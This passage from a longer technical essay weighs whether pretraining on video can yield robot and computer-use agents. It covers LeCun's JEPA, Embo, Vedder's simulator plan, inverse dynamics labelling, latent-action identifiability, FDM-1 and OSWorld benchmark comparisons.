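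This argument is convincing against the strong form. The weak form can easily answer it by pretraining on video and adding the goal and the feedback later, but Sutton rejects that too. He thinks researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck with it, and that methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. The game of Go supports his view. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

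But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days to get there, and no robot can practice pouring tea that many times. Levine, who has spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, disagrees with Sutton here. He told Patel that learning from your own experience takes far too long unless you already know something about what you are doing. Language models are evidence for his view, since DeepSeek's big gain in mathematics came from applying reinforcement learning to a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text.

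## The middle view: video first, then practice

Developers built today's language models by imitation followed by trial and error, and many roboticists want to do the same with video. A model would first learn how scenes change from video of people and objects, then learn how to control a body from its own actions. This view adds a serious practice stage to the weak form of the claim. Yann LeCun, the start-up Embo and the roboticist Kyle Vedder have each proposed a version.

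### What each stage teaches

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), by LeCun and Manyika, LeCun calls a world model unconditional if it only predicts what comes next, and conditional, or causal, if it also takes a proposed action as input. Any video can be used to train an unconditional model, but training a conditional one also requires a record of the actions or a good guess at them.

In the kettle example, a model learns from video how a pour looks and what people tend to do next. It then learns from recordings of the robot that a certain command to the wrist motor tips the kettle by ten degrees. These recordings don't have to show a successful pour, since play data also links commands to movements. Through trial and error, the model learns things that are rare in both sources, such as how early this robot must start tilting back because its motors lag, or what to do when the spout knocks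 the mug.

Proponents hope the second and third stages can be short. If the model can already predict which changes are likely, the robot data only has to show which command causes which change. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of the kind LeCun favours, on over a million hours of web video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings.

Video pretraining and practice can't be separated completely, because a model of what people do is least informative about what they avoid doing. For example, people rarely keep pouring into a full mug, so video may not teach a robot the physics it needs when it makes that mistake during practice.

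### LeCun: predict a summary, then plan

LeCun thinks predicting the next frame is the wrong objective. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame. He would rather have models leave out what they can't predict, as scientists do. The ideal gas law, for example, gives the pressure of a gas without tracking any of its molecules. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company that is working on his approach.

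His design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation x into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor P guesses the next summary from the current one. In the version that takes actions, training reduces an error such as

‖P(E(x_t), a_t) − E(x_{t+1})‖²,

where a_t is the action at time t. For plain video the action drops out. Because the error compares summaries and not images, the encoder can ignore the curtain moving behind the kettle. But it could also ignore everything: if it gave the same numbers for every image, the error would be zero and the model would be useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and says that preventing it is the main difficulty.

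The agent then chooses its actions by search. Given a goal, say an image g of a full mug, it looks for the sequence of actions a_1, …, a_H whose predicted final summary ẑ_H is closest to the goal's:

minimise ‖ẑ_H − E(g)‖² over a_1, …, a_H.

The agent can carry out the first action, look again and make a new plan. A new goal needs no new training, but errors build up as the agent feeds each prediction into the next, so long plans are unreliable. To address this, LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels drop more detail and look further ahead. A high level might predict only that the milk is on the table. This could provide the hours of foresight that Jang wants, though LeCun describes it as something researchers would need, not something he has.

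In this version, practice has the unusual role of correcting the world model. LeCun wants an agent to estimate how reliable its predictions are, try the actions it is unsure about, and adjust the model when it is wrong. He gives the example of eight-month-old babies, who experiment by throwing their toys off the high chair, one after another, and watching them fall. Andrew Wooten of Rhoda also used children and gravity to argue for video pretraining, but his children learned by seeing things fall, not by experimenting.

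### Embo: practice in imagined scenes

Embo (2026) announced itself on November 23 with $110 million in seed funding. It plans to pretrain one model from scratch on internet video, fine-tune it on the experience of its own humanoid robots, and finish with reinforcement learning. Much of the practice would happen inside the model's own predictions. For example, the model would simulate a kitchen, try a movement, predict the result and adjust, so mistakes wouldn't break real objects. Embo wants the model to practice because demonstrations can teach a repetitive job but can't cover everything a robot will meet.

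Embo's founders have done this in games. 刘 (2026), in *英伟达投了！华人科学家造具身大脑，融资8亿元*, reports that the chief executive, Danijar Hafner, led work on the Dreamer series of world models during ten years at Google DeepMind. In 2025 Hafner and Wilson Yan, now Embo's technology chief, presented Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, though it rarely succeeded. It trained on recordings of people playing and practiced within its own predictions, without playing the game itself. But Minecraft's world of blocks is easier to predict than a real kitchen, and the recordings included the players' key presses and mouse movements, which web video lacks.

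Embo hasn't announced any robot results yet. According to 刘, its pretraining will mix robot demonstrations with the video. If so, even a very good robot from Embo wouldn't by itself show how much the video contributed.

### Vedder: practice in a physics engine

Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models closely. By his account, developers first trained language models on whatever text the web offered, then on carefully chosen text, and then by reinforcement learning, which now uses most of the training compute. He puts robotics somewhere between the first two stages.

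Robotics companies fix many mistakes with DAgger, a method in which a person shows the robot what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the corrections are added to the training data. Vedder thinks doing this for every new task is untenable. He also thinks that imitation alone doesn't push a model to learn what causes what. Early chatbots would give a wrong answer and then treat it as evidence in their next answer, and a robot can make a similar mistake. When a person is recorded pouring water into a mug, at most moments they were also pouring a moment earlier, so a policy trained to imitate them may learn to keep pouring because it is already pouring, whatever the state of the mug. Reinforcement learning would penalize that, because the score depends on where the water ends up.

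Vedder thinks the remaining job is to get reinforcement learning to work for robots. He is highly confident that the way to do this is to copy real situations into a conventional simulator, practice there, and transfer what was learned to the real robot.

Vedder relies on web video the least of the three. The pretraining he describes imitates people in first-person video and robots controlled by teleoperation, so he could be right about practice even if YouTube video turns out to be nearly useless for training robots.

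### Where the versions disagree

LeCun's mathematical objection to predicting pixels is weaker than it sounds, because a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time, can produce a plausible next frame without calculating the probability of every possible frame. His objection that predicting pixels wastes effort is stronger, though DreamZero made some progress on unfamiliar tasks while predicting video. Hafner's Dreamer models compromise by predicting compressed frames. The compression has to keep enough detail to redraw the picture, while JEPA's summaries don't. 刘 reports that LeCun publicly cheered Embo's launch, so the two camps may be closer than the interview suggests, or he may just have been being friendly.

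Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaPolicy* that a robot policy can gain foresight just by predicting its next chunk of actions, with no training on future observations. This challenges the view that a robot must imagine the future scene to act well. But the method learns from recorded actions, so it offers no way to use video without action labels.

The disagreement about where to practice matters more for how money is spent. A learned simulator can, in principle, imitate anything in its training data, including splashing water and crumpled cloth. It can also make errors that look realistic. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) mentions video models that produce gorgeous but physically impossible flames. Suppose the water in a simulated mug always stops at the brim because people in the training videos stopped pouring there. A robot practicing in this simulator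 would get full marks even if it never stopped pouring.

Powerful learned simulators, or world models, also often need too much computation for reinforcement learning to take place entirely inside them, according to Paxton (2026) in *Ep#101*. Paxton describes a fix by Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt. The large model predicts how an attempt will go, and a small model handles the computationally heavy step of estimating how the result would change if each action were slightly different.

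Conventional simulators have programmed physics, so water won't stop at the brim unless someone makes a mistake. Their problem is the difference between the program and the world. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines this gap by comparing two next states:

x_{t+1}^sim = f_sim(x_t, u_t, e) and x_{t+1}^real = f_real(x_t, u_t).

Here x_t is the current state, u_t is the robot's command, and e stands for settings, such as mass, that someone has to choose. If the simulated kettle is too light, the robot learns the wrong grip. Reinforcement learning has worked very well for whole-body control of humanoids but hasn't yet produced strong results in handling objects, which Paxton attributes to the difficulty of simulating tasks accurately. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, adds that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures the properties that determine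 success. Vedder's plan depends on reducing that labour, which SceniX, a company World Labs bought, is trying to do. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many adjustable simulated ones.

On present evidence, neither kind of simulator is good enough for most household work. The two could well merge, with programmed physics for rigid objects and learned predictions for water and cloth.

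Nobody has a good estimate of how much real experience a robot needs on top of all this. Embo wants a fleet of humanoids. Vedder's approach needs real scenes to copy and a real robot to check the result. In *From Generalists to Specialists*, Zhang and Anwar argue for general pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on the physical robot, so that it masters a particular job. This avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but World Labs points out that failures on real hardware are slow to find and costly to recover from.

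### Does this concede the sceptics' point?

The middle view includes the robot experience that Levine asked for and the goal and feedback that Sutton asked for, so its supporters have no dispute with either of them over the strong form. But Levine would still reverse the order of the stages, and Sutton would still object to starting with human behaviour at all.

The need for practice doesn't refute video pretraining. The usual argument is that language models needed post-training too, and nobody concludes that pretraining them on text was useless. The comparison isn't exact, though, because GPT-3 could already write correct answers before post-training made it do so more often, whereas a model trained only on video can't control a motor at all. The later stages of training therefore have to build an ability as well as improve one.

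LeCun wouldn't make this reply himself. He says that having experts write answers to retrain a language model becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and that the model still fails on questions nobody thought of. Vedder thinks better of post-training, at least when it rewards results. He credits reinforcement learning with mostly eliminating the confident errors of early chatbots.

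The amount of practice that video pretraining saves a robot is a better measure of its importance than its share of the training. Reinforcement learning would achieve very little with a language model that had never read anything, however much compute it used. If a robot with video pretraining learned new tasks with a tenth of the practice that an otherwise identical robot needed, the weak form would look right. If the other robot caught up within a few days, video pretraining would have been useful but not essential.

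### Questions on which the three positions part

- Can a model recover the actions that a video leaves out? Jang would use captions, and others use inverse dynamics models or latent actions. Levine doubts that a model can make much use of video before it has controlled a body.
- How much do unseen forces matter? Jang expects a little touch data to be enough. Embo and Vedder are counting on practice, which helps only if the simulator gets contact right.
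- Can watching teach the effects of an intervention? LeCun points out that astronomers learned to predict the planets without ever pushing one. Sutton thinks an agent has to act and see what happens.
- Does the missing footage of failures matter? With enough hours of video, some spills will turn up. Practice produces as many as anyone could want, but they are the robot's own spills, and in a learned simulator they may not be realistic.
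- Can a model infer hidden intentions? Jang thinks it must, in order to predict the next hour. In LeCun's design the agent doesn't have to guess what the woman with the kettle wanted, because someone gives it a goal.

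## Text records what people did, video records what a camera saw

Whether a model can recover the actions that a video leaves out depends on how much each action changes the picture. This is mostly not a problem with text, because a document records what its writer typed, and a language model only has to produce text.

### In text, the record is the action

Suppose someone types "brim" after "fill the mug to just below the". The situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Pretraining a language model lowers −log π(a | s), the same quantity that behaviour cloning lowers for a robot's logged movements. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning in which the next situation is always the old text plus the new token, s′ = (s, a). The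 model therefore doesn't have to learn how its actions change the text. The effects of a robot's actions are less certain, since its wrist might turn eight degrees when commanded to turn ten.

The trained language model can act immediately by drawing a token from its policy π(a | s), adding it to the text and repeating. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies the same behavior cloning method to a simulated walking robot, an Atari game and a small language model that completes strings of brackets.

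A model trained on text still has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. After one odd choice, it has to continue from a text that no person would have written, and its mistakes can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid when a model can't represent the writers' behaviour exactly. Training that minimises the sum of the errors at each token can produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

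### In video, the prediction mixes two things

Let x be the frames so far and x′ the next frame. The woman with the kettle took some action a, which the camera didn't record. A video model learns

p(x′ | x) = Σ_a p(x′ | x, a) π(a | x).

The first factor, p(x′ | x, a), describes how the world works, such as what the water does if she tilts her wrist. The second, π(a | x), describes what she tends to do. The sum covers every action she might have taken, and the training loss depends only on the total.

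Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. If the channel changes in 30% of the minutes, a viewer might be pressing the remote in 30% of the minutes, with it working every time. The viewer might also be pressing it in 60% of the minutes, with it working half the time, or nobody might be there and the television might be broken. A model can predict the video perfectly without identifying the right explanation, which an agent would need in order to change the channel. Schur proves that, in general, even unlimited footage of a single demonstrator isn't enough to identify it.

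Footage of several people can help if the model can tell them apart. Suppose the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others. If viewers affect the television only through their actions, those actions must explain the difference. Schur shows that with enough variety among demonstrators, a model can separate the actions and their effects, and a few labelled examples can then identify each action. But in much web video, people's actions aren't the only difference that affects what happens on screen, because the kitchen, kettle and camera usually change with the person.

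Even a model that could separate the two factors would output a picture of a tilting kettle, not a motor command, so the strong form of the claim fails.

### Working backwards to the action

A model that sees the frames on both sides of an action can try to infer it. The probability that the woman takes action a and that frame x′ follows is p(x′ | x, a) π(a | x). Dividing by the total probability of x′, over all the actions b that could have led to it, gives Bayes' rule:

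p(a | x, x′) = p(x′ | x, a) π(a | x) / Σ_b p(x′ | x, b) π(b | x).

This is the quantity that an inverse dynamics model estimates. It depends on the effects of actions and also on the demonstrator's habits.

If the woman either tilts the kettle or holds it still, and the next frame shows the spout lower, she may have tilted it. But sometimes her head camera moves enough to make the spout look lower when she hasn't. If she either tightens her grip or leaves it alone, the handle looks the same both ways.

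| | Tilts, or holds still | Tightens grip, or leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| How often she takes the first action | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the observed frame after the first action | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of the observed frame after the second action | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that she took the first action, given the frame | 89% | 30% |

The 89% is 0.95 × 0.3 divided by (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7). For the grip, the observed frame is equally likely whether or not the grip tightens, so the probability stays at the model's initial 30%, and a million more such clips wouldn't change it. If a developer labels each clip with its most probable action, no clip gets the label "tightens grip", and a robot trained to copy those labels will never tighten its grip.

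Now suppose the developer applies the same inverse dynamics model to a nervous person who takes the first action 80% of the time in both cases. The correct probability for tilting rises only from 89% to 99%, so having learned a different person's habits does little harm. The correct probability for the grip rises from 30% to 80%, but the model will still give 30%.

### When the frames are enough

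Actions are easiest to infer from video when each one has a different visible effect. In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) prove that when the imitator and demonstrator have the same body, matching how the demonstrator's states change is equivalent to matching the actions too, provided each action leads to a different next state. They doubt that this condition often holds, since a robot hand with many joints can make the same movement with countless combinations of forces. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues, however, that learning from states alone is almost equivalent to learning from states and actions in robot tasks with little or no randomness. Both results apply to states, such as the position of every joint, but a camera shows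 only part of the state.

*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) describes two places where information can disappear. Different physical changes can look the same on camera, as with the woman's grip. The same change can also have more than one possible cause. For example, a mug may slide because someone pushed it or because the table tilted.

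Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two actions leave the world in the same state, an imitator can use either. The grip matters because it changes something the camera can't see, which may become visible only when the kettle slips. Later frames can therefore help identify the action, and they also spare the model from having to infer what a person intends to do next. This is why, in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), inferring Minecraft players' actions took about a hundredth as much labelled play as predicting them from earlier frames alone.

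### When a model has to invent the actions

A latent action model learns its codes without labels. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which those codes will match real actions. Each action must have a different effect, and people must sometimes choose differently in the same situation. If everyone always switches the kettle off when it boils, the model can predict the next frame without a code, so it never learns a code for switching it off. Perfectly consistent experts are therefore bad demonstrators for this purpose. The code must also be small, because an unlimited one could store the next frame.

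In existing models, the code that represents an action can also contain the appearance of the next frame. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, using pairs of robot videos that show the same movement with different arms. They gave a model the current frame with one arm and the next frame with the other. If the code had captured only the movement, the model would have drawn the first arm in its new position. Instead, it drew something much closer to the second arm. Lee and colleagues also note that codes learned from first-person video tend to capture the camera's movement, which is a problem for pretraining on footage from head-mounted cameras.

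*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) proves that background movement can make learning from video exponentially harder than learning from recordings with actions. The proof uses a grid of identical mazes, where the agent controls one maze and other players control the rest. A model with a record of the agent's actions can find the one maze that responds to them, but a model without that record has to remember the layout of every maze. In a simple navigation game, models that learned by predicting frames did well until Misra and colleagues added drifting coloured diamonds to the picture, while a model that learned from recorded actions kept working.

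That proof is about the worst case, and it assumes the developer freezes what the model learned from video before training it to act. Most developers keep training the whole model. Misra and colleagues expect video to work well in 3D games, where the player's actions cause most of the changes on screen.

A few labels can resolve much of the ambiguity. Nam and colleagues learned codes from 1,000 unlabelled recordings of simulated walking and running figures, then used 32 labelled recordings to translate the codes into commands. The result is encouraging for the weak form of the claim, though the labelled and unlabelled recordings showed the same bodies doing the same tasks. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that errors in inferred actions accumulate at the edges of the data, where a world model most needs reliable labels. For example, a developer who labels a hundred videos of ordinary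 pouring may still get the wrong action for a person catching a falling mug.

### Text leaves things out too

Text also leaves out much of what people did, so it differs less sharply from video than the heading suggests. Most text on the web is finished, without the deleted drafts, the order in which the writer typed the sentences, or the thinking in between. A two-page proof may follow six months of failed attempts that nobody uploaded. Text also omits most of what writers did away from the keyboard. When a chemist writes "we heated the sample to 80 °C", a model gets the action of writing that sentence, but none of the actions at the bench.

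A language model therefore imitates people as writers, without seeing what they saw. The chemist read the temperature from a thermometer, but a model that learns to write the same kind of sentence has no thermometer, so it learns to supply a plausible number. Rohatgi and colleagues list hidden information among the reasons an imitating robot may be unable to match its expert, and the same problem affects text.

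These gaps didn't stop language models from becoming useful. Reinforcement learning later trained them to write long chains of reasoning of a kind rare on the web. That was possible because the missing reasoning could be written in tokens, which the models could already produce. Video frames can't supply missing motor commands in the same way.

People in instructional videos often say what they are doing and why, and a transcript of that is ordinary training text. Their hands are often visible too. Many robot arms accept a target position instead of a force, so a tracked hand position is close to a command for a robot with a humanlike hand. Silent footage filmed from across the room provides much less information about what people are doing and why.

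Tool use makes text a much more general way to act. A language model can write a search query, a line of code or a target angle for a motor, and software carries it out. The web is full of code and commands that people wrote, so behaviour cloning on text covers many of these actions directly. A video model can also act if an inverse dynamics model converts its predicted frames into commands. But someone has to train the inverse dynamics model on recordings of the particular robot, whereas a language model can read the rules that programmers write down for a text interface.

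Text commands are badly suited to fast, continuous movement, however. Nobody catches a falling mug by writing sentences.

### Many bits, few decisions

An uncompressed high-definition frame takes up about 50 million bits, even when the person in it is making no decision. McCarthy and colleagues describe video as noisy and repetitive, and language as highly compressed. Levine attributes the success of language models partly to this compression, since the writer has already picked out what matters.

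*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates of how much information passes through a person. The retina sends roughly 10 million bits a second, speech carries about 35 bits a second, and behaviour as a whole comes to about 10. The last figure, from Zheng and Meister, is contested. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how much a person reduces uncertainty about a task's outcome each second. A typist's choice of key counts, but how hard they press it doesn't, because the text comes out the same.

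So the figure is a reasonable count of decisions, but not of what a robot has to output. Once the woman decides to pick up the kettle, she can rely on her reflexes and the shape of her hand for much of the movement. A robot needs a source for that lower-level control, and the video shows very little of it.

The imbalance between pictures and decisions also affects training. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) represents each moment of a recording as 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens. Its world model learns to predict the image tokens, which are 97% of the total, and its behaviour-cloning model learns to predict the action tokens. Suppose one model predicted both, with equal weight on every token and the same average error for images and actions. Reducing its image error by 3% would then improve its score about as much as eliminating its action error. Developers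 can give the actions more weight, but only where they have recorded or inferred them.

For the same reason, the number of tokens in a video collection is a poor measure of how much behaviour it contains. A rough alternative is to count decisions. At 10 bits a second, an hour of activity contains 36,000 bits of decisions. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a four-letter token carries about four bits, and the hour is equivalent to about 9,000 tokens. That is close to the 12,000 tokens that a person reads aloud in an hour. On this count, Jang's 100 million hours would be equivalent to about 0.9 trillion tokens, three times GPT-3's training text but less than a tenth of what the largest current models train on. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, and it is probably too high, because people on video spend a lot of time waiting.

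Which count is more useful depends on what the model should learn. If it is learning p(x′ | x, a), how the water moves, a large part of each frame is relevant, and an hour of video contains far more information than 9,000 tokens of text could. If it is learning π(a | x), what a competent person does next, only the decisions are useful. A video collection can therefore be enormous for training a world model but fairly modest for training a policy.

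## Screen recordings, where missing actions can be inferred

Screen recordings are the easiest kind of video to turn into a policy, because the agent uses the same controls as the person in the recording, a keyboard and a mouse, and most actions visibly change the screen. Computers also respond predictably to a given click or key press.

In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used an inverse dynamics model to label 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos with the missing actions, then trained a policy on the labeled videos. The policy played Minecraft competently, but it could not operate other programs, and its context covered only the previous six seconds.

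### Actions that leave no mark

Copying text, like tightening a grip on a kettle, causes no immediate visible change. The copied text appears only when the user pastes it, perhaps minutes later, so a model that labels actions has to look at later frames to infer the copy.

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much later frames help an inverse dynamics model infer actions. They trained the model on recordings of people playing video games, with their keyboard and mouse input logged. Given only the frames up to the moment of an action, the model got 39% of key presses right. With another tenth of a second of video, it got 73% right, and video beyond that added little.

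Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar games. The model labelled between 61% and 86% of key presses correctly in six games it had trained on, but only 48% in the shooter Battlefield 6 and 28% in a forest adventure game, which were both new to it. Players also set their mice to different sensitivities, so the same movement on screen can come from different mouse movements. In Battlefield 6, the model's estimates of mouse movement were off by a factor of more than three, but a short labelled stretch of play brought them to within 7%.

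In office software, labelling models mainly miss keyboard actions. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) trained a labelling model on 154 hours of recordings with logged actions. On held-out recordings, the model detected 80% of scrolls and 76% of clicks, but only 8% of isolated key presses. The labelling model in *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song et al., 2025) has six possible actions (click, release, scroll, type, wait and move), so it can't label keyboard shortcuts. When an expert uses a shortcut to make text bold, an agent trained on such labels will see the text change but not the action that changed it.

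### How FDM-1 works

FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence introduced in February 2026, is by far the largest attempt to train a computer agent this way. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on the 40,000 hours of contractor recordings, then used it to label the actions in the 11-million-hour collection. It trained FDM-1 on part of that collection to predict the next action.

The labelling model uses masked diffusion. It receives all the frames of a recording, with a blank wherever an action might go, and estimates the probability of each possible action in each blank. It fills in the blanks it is most confident about, processes the recording again with those actions included, and repeats this for 16 rounds. If a whole paragraph appears in a document at once, the model can easily label the paste, which is then good evidence for labelling an earlier moment as the copy.

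When Standard Intelligence tried a simpler training objective, typos were "extremely common", probably because a model that fills in each blank separately can mix two plausible answers. For example, if the frames leave it unclear whether someone typed "form" or "from", the model may write "foom".

Long tasks require a long memory, and video normally fills it quickly. FDM-1's encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes of video, at 30 frames a second, into a million tokens, or between five and six tokens per frame. Screen recordings are hard to compress at a fixed rate because a cursor crossing a blank page carries almost no information, while a scrolling page of text carries a lot. Standard Intelligence trained the encoder on a masking task similar to the one used to train Meta's V-JEPA models.

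FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model that predicts the next state of the world, but FDM-1 predicts the next action. In the terms used here, it is a policy trained by behaviour cloning on inferred actions. It doesn't have to predict the video itself, as it would under Jang's plan, so it avoids the problem of image tokens outweighing action tokens.

Each key press, key release and scroll has its own token. Mouse movements are harder to represent as tokens, because a mouse can move any number of pixels between frames. Standard Intelligence splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, divides them by the width and height of the screen, and puts each part into one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and grow exponentially wider for large ones, so the model can be precise when it nears a button. With every movement, the model also predicts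 where the next click will land, which helps it aim.

FDM-1 learned from language as well as video, though it did not start from a language model and doesn't write out its reasoning before it acts. The company's training data includes about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, roughly four times the text that GPT-3 trained on. Nobody has published a version trained without the transcripts, so it isn't clear how much of FDM-1's ability came from the video and how much from the transcripts.

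### How accurate the labels have to be

Standard Intelligence compared models trained on the contractors' actions with models trained on machine labels, testing every saved version of each model 5,000 times on each task. Machine labels gave better results for hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating on-screen controls. On typing and verbal memory, models trained on machine labels still improved, but more slowly than those trained on contractor data. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the labels, which is plausible because a mouse movement that is a few pixels off usually still hits the button, while one wrong key produces a wrong word.

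Song and colleagues ran a cleaner test of label quality by labelling the same tutorial videos twice, once with their own inverse dynamics model and once with TongUI, an older method that uses an existing computer agent to infer what the user did. On a test set of web actions, their labels were 92% accurate, compared with 72% for TongUI's. They then trained two small agents on each set of labels and scored them on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop.

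| Agent | No video | TongUI labels | Inverse dynamics labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, not built for computer use | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B, built for computer use | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Poor labels therefore helped the agent that could barely operate a computer and harmed the one that already had some skill. Training a strong agent on machine-labelled video may make it worse unless the labels are more accurate than the agent's existing behaviour.

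The labelling model is probably less than 92% accurate on real tutorials. It was trained on 600,000 actions that a program performed on live web pages, which required no human labellers, but the test actions came from the same program. Lu and colleagues had people check 500 labels that their own model gave to YouTube tutorials, and only 66% were right. To deal with the wrong labels, they trained on the videos first and then on clean human demonstrations.

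For *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues mostly avoided having to infer actions by using videos in which players show a picture of their game controller in a corner, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. A model read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The group collected 71,000 hours of such video and kept the 40,000 hours in which the player was busiest, since agents trained on all of it did nothing too often. They also hid the controller during training so that the agent couldn't copy the actions from it.

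The resulting agent can play parts of many of the more than 1,000 games in its training data, but it can't follow instructions or plan far ahead. It chooses its next 16 actions from a single frame, and giving it more frames didn't help. Accurate action labels at a large scale therefore didn't produce a general agent. However, the model had only about 500 million parameters, and a bigger one with a longer memory might have learned more from the same videos.

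### What the agents gained

Lu and colleagues extracted 1.52 million actions from 39,000 video tutorials and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. After further training on human demonstrations, the model completed 15.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 9.3% for a version trained only on the demonstrations. A version trained with half the video completed 13.3%, so the second half helped less than the first.

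The version trained with video also improved when the limit rose from 20 actions to 50, going from 14.1% to 15.8%, while the version without video stayed at 9.3%. The tutorials averaged 39 actions each, and many ran past 50, which may have taught the agent to keep going.

Part of that gain came from training data other than the videos themselves. GPT-5 wrote a short explanation of the user's intention before every action, based on the screen and the narrator's words. The training mix also included some examples of matching descriptions to places on the screen. The version without video had neither the explanations nor these examples.

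Song and colleagues also tested the pictures separately from the words and actions, but they put examples from relevant tutorials into the agent's prompt without changing its parameters. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% both without examples and with frames alone. Adding the inferred actions raised its score to 44.4%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 45.5%. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same order. The differences are tiny (1.6 points is about six tasks), but they are less likely to be noise because the order was the same for all three models. The results also fit the argument that a video is much less useful to an agent without the actions.

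Magne and colleagues tested whether skill learned from screen recordings carries over to a new game, which is the more interesting question for general agents. They left one game out of pretraining, then trained the agent on 30 hours of it and compared it with an identical agent that started from scratch. In a 3D role-playing game, pretraining raised success by 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, relative to the agent without it, but by only 5% on tasks specific to that game. The pretrained agent had learned how games usually work, but it still had to learn each game's own rules.

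The driving test is further from FDM-1's training data. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, the model steered a car around a block in San Francisco by pressing arrow keys in a web page. Standard Intelligence compared it with a reasonable control, a model with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. FDM-1 predicted the driver's key presses better from the start and improved faster with more data. This result supports the weak form of the claim more directly than anything else the company has published.

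FDM-1's starting accuracy of 50% in choosing between left, right and no key is less impressive than the comparison. Guessing at random would give 33%, and always choosing "no key" might do much better on a straight road. The company's collection also includes video game playthroughs, so FDM-1 had probably already been trained on video of people steering with arrow keys.

Choi and colleagues tested whether pretraining on games transfers to robots. They pretrained a small model on 259 hours of recorded human play, in some cases adding 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred actions, and then trained it on robot tasks.

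| Test | No game pretraining | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, simulated (LIBERO) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Navigation, simulated (CANVAS) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Moving a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Pretraining on YouTube video made the robot worse at handling objects but better at navigation. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling needs precise labels while navigation benefits from variety, which matches what Standard Intelligence found for typing and mouse movement. On the real arm, the gain was three more cubes placed in the box, with 30 attempts per model. Still, it is surprising that training on keypresses from Stardew Valley helps a robot arm at all.

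### Against agents built on language models

In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the benchmark team's records, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete system at 90.2%. The best agent that Song and colleagues trained on video scored 31.1%.

That isn't a fair comparison, because the agents trained on video were small models from 2025 with a limit of 50 actions, while Fable 5 is an enormous general model with a limit of 100. But language-model agents were ahead in 2025 too. Song and colleagues measured 50.6% for Jedi, a system that uses o3 to plan, before they gave it any videos. The agents they trained on video were also vision-language models, so we can't infer from their scores what a video-first agent would score.

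FDM-1 could, but Standard Intelligence hasn't published a result for it on OSWorld or any other public benchmark. So no video-first agent has matched the language-model agents on a shared test.

The newer OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, doesn't help with this comparison either. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, but changes to the tasks and grading make that score hard to compare with the others. These scores include partial credit for unfinished work. When only finished tasks count, Fable 5.1 gets 41.7%.

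Such scores may overstate how well language models use a screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the interface and use huge amounts of computation to work around clicks. An agent asked to fix a spreadsheet may open a terminal and write a script. This is hard to call a failure, since the spreadsheet gets fixed, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could drag a curve into shape in Blender. Steelman Labs also called larger models and more tokens "a dead end" in July, when the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%. The later scores make that claim look wrong, even allowing for the changed grading.

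FDM-1's more promising advantage is speed. Its test system takes 11 milliseconds to go from a captured screen to an action, a speed that suits dragging, drawing and steering. A fair comparison should include such tasks along with ordinary office work, and measure the time taken.

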